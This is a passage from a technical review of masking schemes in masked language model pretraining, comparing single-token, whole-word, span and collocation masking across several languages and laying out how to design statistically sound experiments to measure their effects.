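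For search, the amount hidden seems to have a lasting effect that training speed doesn't explain. Models trained at higher masking rates spread their internal vectors over more dimensions, but Park and colleagues could not show that this was the cause. Adding a training penalty that spread out the vectors of a model trained with 6% masking improved its search score less than 50% masking did, and lowered its GLUE score. Their final model mixes passages masked at 5% and 50% in every batch and uses a separate output layer for each rate. In the 150-million-parameter test, this combination scored 89.4 on GLUE and 45.1 on BEIR, about as well as the best single rate on each. Their main comparisons vary the rate but not the unit, so they don't show whether masking larger units would also help with search.

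### How far difficulty accounts for the unit

The number of useful predictions a model makes in a given amount of training can explain much of the advantage that masking larger units has on downstream tasks. Single-token masking catches up when it uses its own best masking rate, and the benefits of high rates and of PMI-masking both shrink as training gets longer. The evidence is strong for short training runs in English, but it comes from one set of experiments without repeated pre-training. No recent encoder team has repeated the comparison of units and rates on trillions of tokens.

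The amount hidden explains less about the other effects. PMI-masking beat a scheme that hid equally long word sequences chosen only for their frequency, at the same 15% rate, so it also matters which words are hidden together. Raising the rate can't reproduce the gains in factual recall from schemes that favour names, because it hides names and function words in the same proportions as before. Very high rates and whole-word masking lower different grammar scores.

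## Does the answer depend on the language and on how words are split?

Whole-word and single-token masking differ only on words that the tokenizer splits, so any effect of choosing one over the other should grow with the share of words split. The average number of tokens per word limits that share, because every split word adds at least one token. English averages 1.08 tokens per word with a vocabulary of BERT's size, so the tokenizer splits at most 8% of the words in running text, and at most 15% of the tokens belong to split words. At 1.22 tokens per word, those limits rise to 22% and 36%.

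How much words are split depends on the tokenizer as well as the language. *MoganBert-TR* compares several tokenizers on the same 6,200 Turkish test questions. Its own tokenizer has a vocabulary of 50,000 entries and produces 1.57 tokens per word. The tokenizer of BERTurk, an older Turkish model, has 32,000 entries and produces 1.80. XLM-R's has 250,000 entries but splits Turkish words the most, at 1.94 tokens per word, probably because about 100 languages share its vocabulary.

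### The same English text with smaller vocabularies

Levine and colleagues shrank the vocabulary of their English models to widen the gap between the two schemes, and they also tried an intermediate size. The table gives the SQuAD 2.0 scores and the approximate number of words in a 512-token passage for each of the three vocabulary sizes.

| Vocabulary | Tokens per word | Words per passage | Single tokens | Whole words | Lead of whole words |
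|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1.08 | 474 | 79.3 | 79.7 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 1.22 | 420 | 77.8 | 79.5 | 1.7 |
| 2,000 | 2.06 | 249 | 72.8 | 77.6 | 4.8 |

The middle row shows that the gap widens even with moderate splitting. Cutting the vocabulary from 30,000 entries to 10,000 lowered the whole-word model's score by 0.2 points and the single-token model's by 1.5. The shorter passages put both schemes at the same disadvantage.

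The experiment keeps the language, the text and the type of tokenizer constant, which no comparison between languages can do. But it has only one pre-training run for each combination, and the scores average the middle three of five rounds of further training. A lead of 0.4 could easily be chance, though chance is a much less likely explanation for 4.8. Levine and colleagues also kept the masking rate at 15%, so it is unknown whether single-token masking would recover some of the loss at a higher rate. It is also impossible to tell from a question-answering score whether the single-token model lost any grammar.

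Small vocabularies also split words unusually. The pieces of "e-igen-val-ue" mean little individually, whereas in other languages the pieces often have their own meaning or grammatical function.

### Chinese characters and Chinese words

In most Chinese versions of BERT, each character is a token, so single-token masking hides individual characters. Many words have two or more characters, such as 手机 (mobile phone), which combines "hand" and "machine". Written Chinese puts no spaces between words, so whole-word masking needs a segmenter, a program that marks where each word begins and ends.

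Cui, Che and colleagues (2019), in *Pre-Training with Whole Word Masking for Chinese BERT*, continued training Google's Chinese BERT on Wikipedia with whole-word masking. On the test sets of eight datasets, averaged over ten fine-tuning runs, the new model scored 0 to 0.5 points higher than the original. It gained 0.4 on CMRC 2018, a question-answering test similar to SQuAD, 0.5 on XNLI and nothing on sorting news articles by topic. The largest gain was on a harder set of CMRC questions, where the score rose from 41.3 to 43.9.

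This comparison doesn't isolate the masking scheme, because the new model also had 200,000 more training steps than the original, or about 52 billion tokens given the batch sizes and passage lengths. The experiment didn't include a model that received the same extra training with single characters hidden, so the extra training alone could account for gains of this size.

Wei, Ren and colleagues (2019) ran the missing control a few months later in *NEZHA*. They trained Chinese models of two sizes from scratch, with and without whole-word masking, on the same 10.5 billion tokens of encyclopaedia and news text. The table gives test scores, except for CMRC, where it gives development-set scores.

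| Task | Base, characters | Base, whole words | Large, characters | Large, whole words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMRC (question answering) | 86.35 | 86.25 | 87.20 | 86.62 |
| XNLI (inference between sentences) | 79.32 | 79.11 | 80.44 | 81.17 |
| LCQMC (whether two questions match) | 87.41 | 87.10 | 87.20 | 87.94 |
| Finding names | 98.58 | 98.35 | 97.87 | 97.63 |
| Judging reviews | 95.17 | 95.84 | 95.83 | 96.00 |

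Whole-word masking did worse on four of the five tasks with the smaller model and better on three with the larger one. Every difference is under 0.8 points, and on two tasks the direction of the difference changes with model size. If whole-word masking helps Chinese models on tasks like these, the benefit is too small to detect with single training runs.

A Chinese "whole word" also depends on the segmenter. Cui and colleagues used LTP, while Wei and colleagues used Jieba. *ZEN 2.0* (2021) hides longer groups of characters built from the segmenter's output. It reports higher scores than character masking on every task, and further gains when a more accurate segmenter replaces Jieba. Differences in word boundaries may therefore explain some of the disagreement between Chinese experiments. Segmenting can also slow training. In *Tiny-Scale Chinese BERT Pretraining*, running Jieba during training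 slowed it by 18%.

### Filling one gap or several

Dai, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Whole Word Masking Always Better for Chinese BERT?*, trained three models from scratch on 80 billion characters of news, encyclopaedia text and novels. All three used a masking rate of 15%, but one was trained with single characters masked, one with whole words masked, and one with a mixture of the two. The researchers then tested what the models could predict without further training.

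Their test material came from the writing of people learning Chinese, with corrections by annotators. It contains 10,448 sentences and 19,075 characters to restore. In the insertion task, the model has to fill in characters the writer left out. In the replacement task, it has to supply the right characters where the writer used wrong ones. For example, one learner wrote 破害 instead of 破坏 ("destroy"), so the model is given 破 and has to predict 坏. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model's first choice was correct.

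| Task and length of the gap | Number of gaps | Characters | Whole words | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert one character | 4,555 | 77.2 | 56.6 | 71.3 |
| Insert two | 1,337 | 36.7 | 42.9 | 42.6 |
| Insert three or more | 383 | 13.3 | 19.3 | 20.6 |
| Replace one character | 5,522 | 67.4 | 34.8 | 59.2 |
| Replace two | 2,004 | 20.4 | 25.7 | 26.5 |
| Replace three or more | 305 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 12.4 |

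The character model is better at one-character gaps, by 21 points for insertion and 33 for replacement. The whole-word model leads by 5 or 6 points on two-character gaps. For gaps of three or more characters, the whole-word model leads on insertion and the two tie on replacement, although the replacement test has only 305 such gaps.

Dai and colleagues average the three gap lengths equally, which puts the mixture first on both tasks. But 71% of the gaps are single characters. If each length is weighted by its number of gaps, the character model comes first, with about 65% on insertion against 62% for the mixture and 51% for the whole-word model. The best scheme on this test therefore depends on how often one expects each gap length to occur.

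Dai and colleagues suggest that whole-word masking loses the association between the characters of a word. That is plausible, since the whole-word model is almost never trained to predict 坏 from 破. But the mismatch from the BLiMP comparison applies here too. Even a whole-word model that had learned the word 破坏 perfectly would predict a complete one-character word for a single blank, and would give 坏 a probability close to zero.

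Two further results suggest that both explanations play a part. The whole-word model ranked the correct character among its top ten guesses in 80% of the single insertions, but ranked it first in only 57%. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues continued training Google's Chinese BERT, which ranks the right character first in 76.0% of single insertions. Further training with whole-word masking lowered the score to 61.2%, whereas further training with character masking raised it to 79.2%. The drop shows that whole-word training changed predictions the model could already make, but not whether the model lost the association or learned to predict something else.

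Some single-character gaps are complete words, such as 不 ("not"), which a learner left out of one test sentence. A whole-word model is trained on many such blanks, so scoring them separately from gaps inside longer words would help to distinguish the two explanations. Dai and colleagues do not divide the results this way.

The differences nearly disappear on downstream tasks. Averaged over six tasks, the three models that started from BERT scored 71.0 with character masking, 71.3 with whole-word masking and 71.2 with the mixture. Those that started from a Chinese RoBERTa scored 72.4, 72.2 and 72.5.

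The models trained from scratch look less equal, with scores of 68.7, 70.8 and 70.7, and the whole-word model beats the character model on all six tasks. However, just over half of its 2.1-point lead comes from CSL, a keyword-recognition task, where the character model scored only 68.7. Google's BERT, also trained by hiding single characters, scored 81.8 on the same task, so character masking is unlikely to be the cause of the low score. Dai and colleagues reasonably conclude that the choice of masking scheme matters little for these tasks.

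*Tiny-Scale Chinese BERT Pretraining* also tested whether a character's internal vector changes with its meaning. It compared the vectors of three characters with several senses, such as 打 ("to hit"), across three sentences each. The vectors were more alike in the whole-word model, with an average similarity of 0.88 against 0.77 in the single-token model. This could mean that whole-word masking makes a model less sensitive to a character's sense in context. But the whole-word model's vectors for entire sentences were also more alike, so its vectors may simply be closer together in general. With only nine sentences, the test is weak evidence either way.

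A tokenizer can also make the masking scheme matter less for Chinese. Zhao and colleagues gave their model a vocabulary of 32,000 entries that includes common groups of characters. On texts of up to 512 characters, each token covers 1.35 characters on average, compared with 1.10 for an older Chinese model. A word that fits into one token can't be partly masked, so the two schemes treat it the same way.

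### French and German

*CamemBERT* (Martin, Muller and colleagues, 2019) compared the masking schemes in French, with a vocabulary of 32,000 entries. The comparison was run on two collections of web text, OSCAR and CCNet, which gives two independent pairs of pre-training runs. Having two pairs is unusual in this literature and allows a simple check on whether a difference between the schemes is due to chance.

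They measured parsing on four French collections of annotated sentences, as the percentage of words that a parser joins to the right word with the right label. They tested each model both by training it further as a parser and by giving its internal vectors to a separate parser. The table shows parsing averages over the four collections, calculated from the separate test scores, and the scores for finding names and for the French part of XNLI.

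| Training text | Masking | Parsing, model trained further | Parsing, vectors given to a separate parser | Finding names | XNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | Single tokens | 89.7 | 90.0 | 89.2 | 81.2 |
| OSCAR | Whole words | 89.9 | 89.6 | 89.1 | 81.9 |
| CCNet | Single tokens | 89.8 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 81.8 |
| CCNet | Whole words | 90.0 | 90.0 | 89.3 | 81.9 |

Whole-word masking made almost no difference to parsing, the most direct test of syntax here. It raised scores by 0.2 points with both collections when the model was the parser, and either left them unchanged or lowered them by 0.4 when a separate parser used the model's vectors. On XNLI, the whole-word model led by 0.7 points with OSCAR but only 0.15 with CCNet. Martin and colleagues write that the result surprised them, because they had expected whole-word masking to help more with parsing and names.

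*On the importance of pre-training data volume for compact language models* (2020) describes a later, smaller version of the French model CamemBERT that masks single tokens instead of whole words. It made this change because the original CamemBERT team had since found that whole-word masking had "at best a marginal impact" on downstream tasks.

The German results look much more favourable to whole-word masking. German often joins several words into a long compound, which gives a tokenizer more to split. *German's Next Language Model* (Chan, Schweter and Möller, 2020) compares two models of the same size trained on 163 gigabytes of text, one with whole-word masking and one without. The whole-word model scored 78.2 against 74.5 on detecting offensive tweets, 50.9 against 48.0 on sorting them into four types, and 88.0 against 87.4 on finding names. Its average lead was 2.4 points.

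Several details of the evaluation make that lead less certain. Chan and colleagues saved each model at regular intervals, tested every saved version and reported the best. The best whole-word version came after 2 million steps and the best single-token version after 3.9 million. For the two tweet tasks, they ran the further training three times and kept the best run, because the scores varied a lot. They also stopped and restarted training at 2 million steps, and the performance of their base-sized models dipped around then.

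The single-token model may simply have done badly. It scored 0.2 points lower on average than an older German BERT of the same size that also hid single tokens, despite having ten times as much training text. The whole-word model trained on the larger collection beats the older model by 2.2 points, but some of that lead may come from the additional text. When Chan and colleagues trained a whole-word model on the older model's text, it led by 1.25 points. Whole-word masking may explain that lead, but a different team trained the older model, so the two models may differ in more than masking.

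### Languages with long words

The argument for whole-word masking seems strongest for languages that build words from many parts. Turkish adds endings one after another, as in *ev-ler-imiz-de* ("in our houses"). *HUKUKBERT* (2026), which presents a model for Turkish law, argues that single-token masking in such a language often lets a model "trivially" predict endings without learning the roots that carry the meaning. Its masking therefore includes whole words (20%), runs of tokens (20%) and runs of words (30%), but the argument is a reason for this design, not a measured result.

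An ending is often harder to predict than the missing piece of "eigenvalue". After *ev-*, "house", the next piece could be *-ler* for the plural, *-de* for "in", or one of many others, so the model has to use the rest of the sentence to choose and gets practice in grammar. It also learns to match the ending to the stem, because the Turkish plural is *-ler* in *evler*, "houses", but *-lar* in *arabalar*, "cars". Whole-word masking hides both the stem and the ending, and the model predicts each piece separately, so it could give both *ev-* and *-lar* a high probability without extra penalty for the mismatch, just as a model can allow "New Lumpur". In Turkish, then, single-token masking might teach more about word forms, and whole-word masking more about which word fits the context.

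*MoganBert-TR* does not compare the two schemes because most words in its Turkish sample are single tokens, but the English vocabulary experiment suggests that this is a weak reason. With the 10,000-entry vocabulary, at least 78% of words were single tokens, and whole-word masking still led by 1.7 points. If Turkish followed the English pattern, the lead at 1.57 tokens per word would be about 3 points on a similar task. But Turkish endings are meaningful units rather than arbitrary fragments, so the English figures may be a poor guide.

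Sinhala and Tamil also have rich word formation, but whole-word masking gave no consistent gain in finding translations. *Linguistic Entity Masking to Improve Cross-Lingual Representation of Multilingual Language Models* attributes the poor results of whole-word and span masking to long masked stretches that leave too little context. At the same masking rate, the total amount of visible text hardly changes, so the missing context would have to be in the words nearest the masked ones. This drawback of masking long words would grow as words are split into more pieces, as should the benefit.

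These differences are uncertain because they vary widely between news sources. For English and Sinhala, whole-word masking scored 4.3 points higher than single-token masking on one source, 3.3 lower on another, 1.7 higher on a third and the same on the fourth. That variation is far larger than whole-word masking's average lead.

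## How would the effect be measured?

A good test would change only the masking scheme, train several models under each scheme, and score every model on more than one kind of masked text. The published comparisons each meet some of these conditions. Joshi and colleagues trained five models, changing only the method of choosing which tokens to hide, but they trained each model once, at a single masking rate. Wettig and colleagues varied both the unit of text masked and the masking rate, again with one run per setting. *Dynamic Masking Rate Schedules for MLM Pretraining* (2023) reports three runs per setting and a grammar test, but it varies only the rate.

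### The experiment, step by step

The experimenter first has to keep the text, tokenizer, network and training settings the same across masking schemes, because any of them can shift a grammar score as much as the masking scheme does. When Samuel and colleagues trained their single-token model on 100 million words of Wikipedia and books instead of the British National Corpus, its BLiMP score fell from 83.4 to 82.0. Changing one training or design setting at a time moved the score by up to 0.9 points. A weaker penalty on large weights lowered it by 0.7 points, and a simpler way of encoding word positions raised it by 0.6. The span model scored only 0.8 points higher than the single-token model. If the best settings differ between schemes, the experimenter can tune each scheme separately, using the same number of trials for each and data that is not in the final test.

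One program should then produce all the masks. Zhang and colleagues describe a suitable one for spans, which draws a list of span lengths and a list of gaps, lays them alternately along the passage, and drops spans until the remaining ones cover 15% of the tokens. It masks single tokens if every span length is set to 1, and it could mask whole words and collocations if it took the span lengths from the text. All schemes should also treat the chosen tokens the same way, preferably by replacing every one with the mask symbol, because Huebner and colleagues found that leaving 10% of them visible can distort a grammar score.

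The experiment should vary the masking unit and the masking rate separately. A reasonable grid has four units (single tokens, whole words, random spans and collocations) and three rates (15%, 30% and 50%). Because a higher rate normally means more predictions, the experimenter should compute the loss on the same number of tokens in every condition. *Dynamic Masking Rate Schedules for MLM Pretraining* includes a test of this kind. A model whose masking rate fell from 30% to 15% during training averaged 84.29 on GLUE, against 83.83 for a constant 15%. When the loss covered only 15% of the tokens throughout, the falling rate scored 83.71, so its advantage depended on the extra predictions.

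Finally, every model should face every kind of blank. Sentence scores can hide one token at a time, one word at a time or a whole collocation, and each favours models trained on similar blanks. A simple way to separate this advantage from real ability is to write the score of a model trained with scheme i and tested with blanks of type j as

score(i, j) = a + bᵢ + cⱼ + mᵢⱼ

Here a is the overall average, bᵢ is the general ability of models trained with scheme i, cⱼ is how easy the test blanks are, and mᵢⱼ is the advantage or disadvantage of that combination. The figures in this table are invented.

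| Training | Tested with one token hidden | Tested with one word hidden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 84 | 82 | 83.0 |
| Whole words | 80 | 83 | 81.5 |

The single-token model leads by 4 points on the usual test but trails by 1 when whole words are hidden. Its average lead is 1.5 points. The other 2.5 points of its lead on the usual test come from the match between training and test, assuming that a mismatch lowers both models' scores by the same amount. The experimenter can check the result on the pairs in which the tokenizer leaves every word whole, where all the scoring methods agree.

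### Why one run per scheme is not enough

Two models trained in the same way will differ because they start from different random weights and see the text in a different order. BLiMP's size gives a misleading sense of security about this. If its 67,000 pairs were independent, a model with a true accuracy of 84% would have a sampling error of

√(0.84 × 0.16 / 67,000) = 0.0014, or 0.14 points

That is how much the score would typically change if Warstadt and colleagues generated a new set of pairs. This estimate is too low because the pairs in each set share a template, and it leaves out the variation between training runs, which more test pairs can't reduce.

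For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT-base 25 times to study this variation, and released all 25 models. Google's original BERT fell within their range on most tasks, but it beat all 25 on QQP and did worse than they did on SQuAD. Sellam and colleagues note that small differences in the training setup may have contributed. This is a reason to train a new baseline when comparing masking schemes. The 25 models can also be scored on BLiMP, with no new training, to measure how much scores vary under single-token masking.

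*Dynamic Masking Rate Schedules for MLM Pretraining* gives a rough idea of the variation between training runs. It reports average BLiMP scores of 82.70 for a falling masking rate, 82.44 for a constant 15% and 82.13 for a constant 30%. It treats the 15% model as level with the best because the gap of 0.26 is within one standard error. If that is the standard error of three training runs, the standard deviation between runs is at least 0.26 × √3, or 0.45 points. The 30% model is not treated as level with the best, so its gap of 0.57 is more than one standard error, which puts its standard deviation below about 1.0.

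Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained a left-to-right model with 3 billion parameters three times and got BLiMP scores of 79.7, 80.2 and 81.3, a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Three runs give only a loose estimate, and left-to-right models may vary more or less than masked ones, but 0.5 to 0.8 points is a sensible working range for the standard deviation.

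With a standard deviation of 0.5, two runs of the same scheme would differ by more than 0.8 points about a quarter of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.8, they would do so about half the time. The span model's lead on BLiMP could therefore easily be chance. The whole-word model's loss of 3.4 points is very unlikely to be, since even with the larger standard deviation, a gap that big would appear only about three times in 1,000.

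BLiMP scores also change during a single run. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared models with and without a special warm-up phase in 12 settings. In six of them, the BLiMP difference at the end of training had the opposite sign from the average difference over the second half of training. The difference in average downstream score never changed sign. In a longer run, one model's BLiMP score fell from 79.5 to 64.4 between 84 billion and 100 billion tokens, while its downstream average rose from 56.8 to 59.1. Testing only the final model may capture a temporary dip, so it is better to average the scores of several saved versions.

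An occasional run also goes wrong. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained left-to-right models of five sizes ten times each and found two outliers among the 50 runs, both at the largest size and both with spikes in training loss. If a masking scheme were tested with only one run, a failure like this would look like an effect of the scheme. Even normal runs with similar accuracy gave different answers to many individual questions, and their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect.

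### How many runs?

The number of runs depends on the size of the difference the experimenter wants to detect. The usual approximation is

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

In this formula, n is the number of runs per scheme, σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the true difference between the schemes. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If δ is 0.8 points and σ is 0.5, the formula gives 6.1 runs per scheme. The number rises to 8 because the experimenter has to estimate σ from the same few runs. The table applies the same correction throughout.

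| True difference in BLiMP score | Runs per scheme if σ = 0.5 | Runs per scheme if σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 (whole words and single tokens) | 2 | 3 |
| 0.8 (spans and single tokens) | 8 | 17 |
| 0.3 (masking rates of 15% and 30%) | 45 | 113 |

Three runs would be enough to confirm the whole-word model's loss under the usual scoring method, but far too few to confirm the smallest difference in the table. *Dynamic Masking Rate Schedules for MLM Pretraining* describes the 15% model as significantly better at grammar than the 30% model, with a gap of 0.31. Given three runs each and the deviation implied by the paper's results, that gap is at most 1.2 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

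The computing time is manageable for models of BERT's size. Each run of the base model in that study took about 10 hours on eight A100 graphics processors. The grid of 12 conditions with eight runs each would need 96 runs, or 40 days on one such machine. Comparing only single-token and whole-word masking would take less than a week.

Sellam and colleagues recommend analysing the results with the Multi-Bootstrap. This method redraws the training runs at random with replacement, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. It redraws the test questions in the same way, then recalculates the difference between the two schemes. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives a range that reflects the choice of both runs and questions. If the experimenter instead continues training the same 25 models under each scheme, each pair of results shares a starting point.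 The method can then compare the pairs directly, which usually requires fewer runs.

### Results by phenomenon

An average over all of BLiMP can hide opposite changes in different parts of grammar. Sun, Dillon and Iyyer (2022), in *How Much Do Modifications to Transformer Language Models Affect Their Ability*, trained small left-to-right models on about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia and changed one thing in each. One model ignored every token it already predicted with a probability above 0.9, which is close to what the shortcut argument recommends for masked models. It averaged 75% on BLiMP, the same as the ordinary model, but on one set of island sentences it scored 89% and the ordinary model scored 69%. That difference may be due to chance, because the paper doesn't mention repeated runs, and testing four modified models on 67 sets gave 268 chances for a large accidental difference.

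Scores vary much more on some phenomena than on others for reasons unrelated to the hidden unit. The table gives the lowest and highest scores when training time varies, in Samuel and colleagues' four single-token models, and when the random seed varies, in Yamaguchi and colleagues' three runs.

| Phenomenon | Four training lengths, masked model | Three runs, left-to-right model |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | 67.1–72.6 | 72.4–79.3 |
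| Negative polarity items | 82.4–85.0 | 58.5–66.5 |
| Island effects | 72.1–75.0 | 68.2–71.6 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 91.7–92.6 | 85.5–87.2 |
| Argument structure | 80.7–82.0 | 80.0–81.8 |
| All of BLiMP | 83.2–83.5 | 79.7–81.3 |

Quantifier scores vary by 5 to 7 points even when the masking scheme stays the same, while agreement and argument structure scores vary by less than 2. The whole-word model's losses on agreement and argument structure are therefore more credible than the span model's gain on quantifiers. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), which studies how models learn noun phrases built from verbs, found a similar pattern. Three runs mostly agreed closely across 3,264 combinations of phenomenon and training setup, and the few phenomena with large disagreements tended to have low accuracy.

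Repeated runs can also overturn a result for a single phenomenon. Wettig and colleagues used one run per rate and found that scores on island effects fell steadily as the masking rate rose. *Dynamic Masking Rate Schedules for MLM Pretraining* used three runs per rate and reported an island score of 76.2 at 15% masking and 78.3 at 30%. The filler-gap score did fall, from 78.4 to 77.4.

Many published results don't allow this kind of check. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on the syntactic abilities of language models. Of the 25 with usable English BLiMP scores, 14 give only the average. The models with detailed scores ranked in much the same order on every phenomenon. The whole-word model doesn't fit this pattern, because it lost heavily on argument structure but gained on islands. This uneven profile is a reason to suspect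 the scoring method, or a specific gap in what the model has learned, rather than a generally worse model.

An experimenter who tests 12 phenomena separately at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. It therefore helps to name in advance the phenomena that a scheme should affect. For example, the experimenter can make a clear prediction about how whole-word masking affects agreement endings, but no prediction about quantifiers.

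### What a probe score needs beside it

Part of a probe's score can come from the classifier, and the simplest check is to run the same probe on an untrained network. Compared with that baseline, pre-training raised Samuel and colleagues' scores by only about 10 points for coreference but almost 29 for grammatical relations, which leaves more room for a difference between masking schemes to appear.

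Hewitt and Liang proposed another check in 2019, called a control task. The tester gives each word a fixed random label, so that "editor" might always be 7 and "checks" always 3. A classifier can learn these labels only by memorising words. Selectivity is the real score minus the control score. Suppose two models both score 95 on parts of speech, but score 70 and 85 on the control task. Their selectivities are 25 and 10, so the second model's result depends more on memorising.

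Each masking scheme might change how easily a classifier can identify a word from its vector. If whole-word masking made words easier to identify, probe scores could rise even if the model had learned no more about grammar. The tester should therefore run the control task for every scheme.

Van der Wal and colleagues used a third method, which charges the probe for its own complexity:

cost = Σ −log p(label | vector) + KL(classifier's weights ‖ simple weights)

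The first term measures how badly the classifier predicts the labels. The second grows as the classifier's weights move away from a starting assumption that most of them are close to zero. A classifier that memorises a long list of words needs complicated weights, which increase the second term. Van der Wal and colleagues then divided the total by the total for an untrained model. Their probe results followed similar paths in all ten runs of each model size, which suggests that probe results vary less between runs than BLiMP scores do.

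To find out whether the model *uses* the information that a probe detects, the experimenter has to change the model's internal vectors and see whether its predictions change. Graichen and colleagues found that only 19% of studies intervene this way. They also found that the number of probing studies of models that read in both directions fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after an influential critique of the method.

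### Shuffled text and artificial languages

Downstream tasks need their own control, because the models that Sinha and colleagues pre-trained on shuffled text in 2021 still did well on many of them. Shuffled text could also help explain the gains from masking larger units.

The experimenter would also train a set of models for each scheme on text with the words of each sentence in random order. If collocation masking beat single-token masking by 2 points on a task after training on normal text, and by the same margin after training on scrambled text, word order could not explain the gain. If the lead disappeared with scrambled text, the gain would depend on word order, as most of English syntax does. The program would have to keep the pieces of each word together and choose the hidden words before scrambling the sentence, because it could not find the collocations afterward and would hide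 different words in the two versions.

Artificial languages allow more exact measurements. In English, nobody knows the true probability of each word in a blank, so a high penalty can mean a poor model or an unpredictable blank. When a known grammar generates the language, the experimenter can calculate the best possible prediction and subtract its penalty from the model's, leaving the model's own error. Lasri and colleagues used such a language to study how many words to hide, but they did not compare hiding different units of text.

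An artificial language for comparing masking units could include words made of a stem and an ending, pairs of words that nearly always occur together, and verbs that agree with distant subjects. The experimenter could raise the average from 1.1 tokens per word to 2 without changing the grammar, which is impossible when comparing English with Turkish because their grammars differ. Training such small models dozens of times would take little compute. The experiment would mainly test whether models trained with single-token and whole-word masking reach the same error on every kind of blank, as the theory predicts for unlimited training, and how quickly each gets there.

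Results from artificial languages may not carry over to real ones. Earlier researchers had warmed up small left-to-right models on an artificial language of interleaved brackets, such as ( [ ( ] ) ), before training them on English. They attributed the gains to grammatical structure learned from the brackets. Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the idea with larger models and more text. In the setting they trained three times, the warm-up raised the downstream average by 1.7 to 1.9 points, while its effect on BLiMP was −0.3, +0.1 and +0.9. They conclude that the gains come from a better ability to retrieve earlier text, with no consistent sign of better grammar.

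### Rare words

Ordinary BLiMP uses mostly common words, which a tokenizer usually leaves whole. It is therefore weakest at testing words split into several tokens, where whole-word and single-token masking differ most. Two recent tests vary word frequency.

*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilds all 67 sets of BLiMP at three levels of word frequency, with 67,000 pairs at each level. One pair with common words is "Andrea isn't avoided by Irene" and "Andrea isn't responded by Irene", and one with rarer words is "All fitters are lauded by most laymen" and "All fitters are toiled by most laymen". A word at the rarest level occurs roughly once in 6 million to once in 60 million words of ordinary English, or about 2 to 16 times in a corpus of 100 million words. Nearly every entry in Samuel and colleagues' vocabulary occurs more than 100 times in their corpus, so their tokenizer would split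 almost all of these rare words.

White and Arase tested seven left-to-right models without instruction training. Their accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points between the most common and the rarest words. Agreement stayed stable or improved, while the largest losses came on contrasts that depend on knowing a particular word, such as whether a verb takes an object. This creates a complication for comparing masking schemes. Argument structure gets harder with rare words even for models that never see a blank, so a drop there doesn't prove that split words cause the problem. The useful measurement is how the *gap* between two schemes changes:

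change in gap = (single-token − whole-word, rare words) − (single-token − whole-word, common words)

If the scoring method penalises the whole-word model for split words, this number should be large when the test hides one token at a time and close to zero when it hides whole words. A positive number under both methods would suggest that whole-word masking teaches less about rare words.

Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) built the *LongTail-Swap* test from the training text of the model being tested, so they know how often that model saw each word. Another language model, Llama 3.1, wrote example sentences for words ranging from those seen once to those seen more than 512 times. A program then swapped words between sentences. For example, it turns "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea" into "The boat is sleeping on the mat" and "The cat is sailing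 on the sea". Other parts of the test swap different forms of a word, such as "sleep" and "sleeping", or break grammatical agreement.

The 16 models tested were trained on 10 million or 100 million words. For those trained on 10 million, accuracy fell by about 21 points from the most frequent words to the rarest. The models' scores were also about 1.3 times as spread out on rare words as on frequent ones. A test on rare words is therefore more likely to reveal a difference between masking schemes.

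The swapped sentences have another advantage for masked models. Each word appears once in a correct sentence and once in an incorrect one. If the tester compares the total score of the two correct sentences with that of the two swapped sentences, any fixed penalty for a split word cancels out, leaving only the part that depends on context. This would reduce the mismatch without a new scoring method, but it would not remove it completely, because a model's difficulty with a partly hidden word can vary with the sentence.

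### Many schemes and several measures at once

Goel, Walton and Aghazadeh (2026), in *Learning Task-Specific Antibody Representations via Function-Aware Masking*, used a design close to the one described here, but with proteins instead of text. They trained masked models on about 500,000 antibody sequences, with amino acids as tokens, and compared random masking with seven schemes that hide runs of neighbouring tokens or favour positions with a particular biological role. Every scheme hid 15% of the tokens, and they trained a model three times with each. They measured seven properties separately and included an untrained network as a control. One run took about five hours on a single graphics processor.

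The table gives three of the seven measures, with the standard deviation over the three runs in brackets. Higher is better.

| Scheme | Restoring a loop that helps to bind the target | Finding the positions that touch the target | Predicting distant parts that touch each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.000 (0.000) | 0.130 (0.001) | 0.071 (0.004) |
| Random tokens | 0.039 (0.011) | 0.821 (0.012) | 0.604 (0.011) |
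| Random spans | 0.204 (0.006) | 0.852 (0.003) | 0.597 (0.041) |
| Favouring the loops | 0.231 (0.005) | 0.805 (0.025) | 0.627 (0.079) |
| Favouring contact positions | 0.061 (0.034) | 0.864 (0.011) | 0.691 (0.031) |

The largest effect, a nearly sixfold gain over random masking, appears on the test that most resembles the training task. In that test, the model has to restore a whole loop of neighbouring tokens, and random masking gives it little practice at that. Masking random spans achieves most of this gain without any biological information. The other two measures use probes on frozen models. The gains there are smaller, but favouring contact positions still beats random masking by several standard errors.

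Goel and colleagues emphasise that nearly every specialised scheme came first on at least one measure, but some of those wins mean little. For example, random spans came first at predicting how suitable an antibody is for development, scoring 0.362 against 0.358 for random tokens, but both scores have a standard deviation of about 0.02. With eight schemes and seven measures, several winners will have come first by chance, even after three runs each.
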